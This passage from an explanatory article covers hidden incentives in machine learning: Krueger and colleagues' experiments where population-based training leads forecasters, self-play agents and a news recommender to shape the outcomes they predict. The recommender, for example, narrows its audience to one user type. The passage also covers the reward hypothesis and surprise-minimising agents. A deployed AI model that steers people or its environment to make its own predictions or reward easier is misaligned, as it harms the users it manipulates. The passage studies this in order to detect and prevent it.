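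Models trained by ordinary gradient descent, which makes small corrections after each error, almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many models in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the models often learned to make the bad guess. Both setups used the same measure of error, but population-based training also copied whole models based on results that their earlier guesses had influenced.

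The second test was a game in which an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The agent was supposed to consider only its immediate reward, so it should never cooperate. Simple policy-gradient agents passed this test too, while population-based training often made them cooperate.

Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, sometimes failed even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent tends to repeat its actions, so it mostly cooperates just after having cooperated, when rewards are higher. It can then mistake the benefit of its previous action for a benefit of its current one. Ignoring future rewards therefore doesn't reliably hide the incentive.

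Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that another learner received the later benefit of each action. This context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to almost the level of ordinary training. But with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also wouldn't help with the bank forecasts, because each forecast changes the outcome that determines its score.

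Their last experiment simulated a news service. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made the users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused extra change only once accuracy exceeded 60%. Context swapping did not work well in this experiment. The recommender was a one-layer network in an environment built to contain these effects, so the experiment shows how the problem can arise but doesn't measure how large it is in real services.

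#### Which training favours a predictable world

We can apply the same distinctions to the bank forecasts. In the last row, each forecaster serves a separate town.

| How the forecaster learns | Where its forecast ends up | Does training favour predictable outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Once, from records older than its forecasts | The old failure rate | No |
| By repeatedly fitting the latest outcomes | 50% | No |
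| By following the forecast's full effect on error | 0% or 100% | Yes |
| By copying whichever forecasters had the lowest error | 0% or 100% | Yes |

A language model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text belongs in the first row, because its predictions can't change that text. Later training can let a model affect what it predicts, as it did for Wang's agents, which were rewarded in household tasks for predicting the environment they acted in.

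Work on performative prediction doesn't always treat the last two rows as failures. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes the field's aim as finding algorithms whose models do well on the data those models induce. In the bank example, only forecasts of 0% or 100% fully achieve that aim, and the error gives no reason to prefer the one that saves the banks. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes that practitioners assess how strongly a model's predictions change its environment and how severe the changes are. This assessment would distinguish the two forecasts because it includes what happens to the banks as well as the error.

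### Whether every objective is a reward in disguise

One might reply that all these systems maximise a reward, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

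They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The preferences must satisfy four classic conditions:

- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared, even if the result is indifference.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
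- Continuity: some mixture of the best and worst of three lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one.

Given these conditions, each history has a utility u, and we can always define

reward for a step = u(history including the step) − u(history before it)

The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues call this a trivial solution, because the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

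A reward that depends only on the latest step, called a Markov reward, requires a fifth condition. Putting a step t in front of a history h must give

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An agent that values total surprise in the three-room world breaks this condition. A first pull of lever 1 and a first pull of lever 2 are each worth 3 bits. If we put a pull of lever 1 in front of both, the first history is still worth 3, because the second pull of lever 1 brings no surprise, but the other history is now worth 6. The formula would have to give them the same value. Adding a list of the levers already pulled to the state solves this, and Bowling and colleagues use the same kind of repair for a goal that penalises risk.

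A similar repair works for active inference if the agent's beliefs are exact. Treating the belief as the state, we can write

reward = log₂ preferred(o) + information gain from o

The average reward is the expected free energy with the sign reversed. With flat preferences, an untried lever gives an average reward of −4 + 3 = −1, and its expected free energy is 1. An agent that maximises this reward chooses the same actions as one that recursively minimises expected free energy. The designers of the second agent can still have good reasons to describe it by its preferences, but the formula alone doesn't show that it has no reward function.

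Enlarging the state doesn't make every objective expressible as a reward. Suppose a designer wants as much information as possible while keeping expected surprise at or below 2 bits. Option X brings 3 bits of each and option Y brings 1 bit of each, so Y is better because X breaks the limit. If each option is instead given a 50% chance of being replaced by the dark room, which brings neither information nor surprise, X brings an expected 1.5 bits of each and Y only 0.5. X is now within the limit and becomes the better option. This violates the independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option in the same proportion can't reverse their ranking. No reward can therefore express the goal, even one that depends on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained goals in general.

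Entropy objectives can violate independence too. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose which of two rooms to spend its whole life in. The distribution of rooms has an entropy of 1 bit across many such lives, but 0 within each life. A history-dependent reward can represent a preference for variety within a life, because the history records where the agent has been, but it can't represent a preference for variety across lives. An agent with that second preference is indifferent between the two rooms but would rather toss a coin than be certain of getting either one, which violates independence.

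*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives further examples of tasks that no Markov reward can capture, and algorithms that find a Markov reward for a task if one exists. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to exclude goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. The hypothesis may therefore not cover the goals of a designer who can't rank exploration against safety.

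Some objectives cannot be written as reward functions. For those that can, knowing this is little help in predicting which agents get stuck. Total surprise and information gain can both be written as history-dependent rewards, but only an agent that maximises total surprise stays at a TV whose odds it knows.

### Whether selection by surprise is what matters

A rival claim is that the failures depend on whether something selects actions by their effect on surprise. The experiments with hidden incentives support this, because adding population-based training changed the models' behaviour while the measure of error stayed the same. The bank forecasts also support it, because every forecaster affects how predictable the banks are, but only those selected for that effect move to forecasts of 0% or 100%.

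Selecting actions by surprise isn't enough to produce a failure. The agent that minimised surprise in Tetris kept playing because the modified game offered no easy escape. For an active inference agent that strongly prefers food, the dark room is a bad choice because the agent selects actions partly by how surprising their outcomes would be under its preferences. An agent that selects actions by information gain responds only to surprise it can learn from. The claim therefore has to specify which probabilities define surprise, whether noise counts, and what the environment allows.

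A predictable outcome also doesn't prove that anything selected for it. In the simulated news service, the audience changed even without population-based training, because showing users an article increased their interest in similar ones. An agent may likewise stay in a dark room because its food is there.

We can distinguish these cases by changing an action's effect on surprise without changing its other effects. Suppose we put a randomly flickering lamp in the dark room. An agent that came for the predictability should leave if it can find another unchanging place, while one that came for the food should stay. For learners, context swapping similarly separates an action from its later benefit to the learner that took it. It removed most of the unwanted behaviour in Krueger and colleagues' two simple tests, which is good evidence that selection for the later benefit had caused that behaviour.
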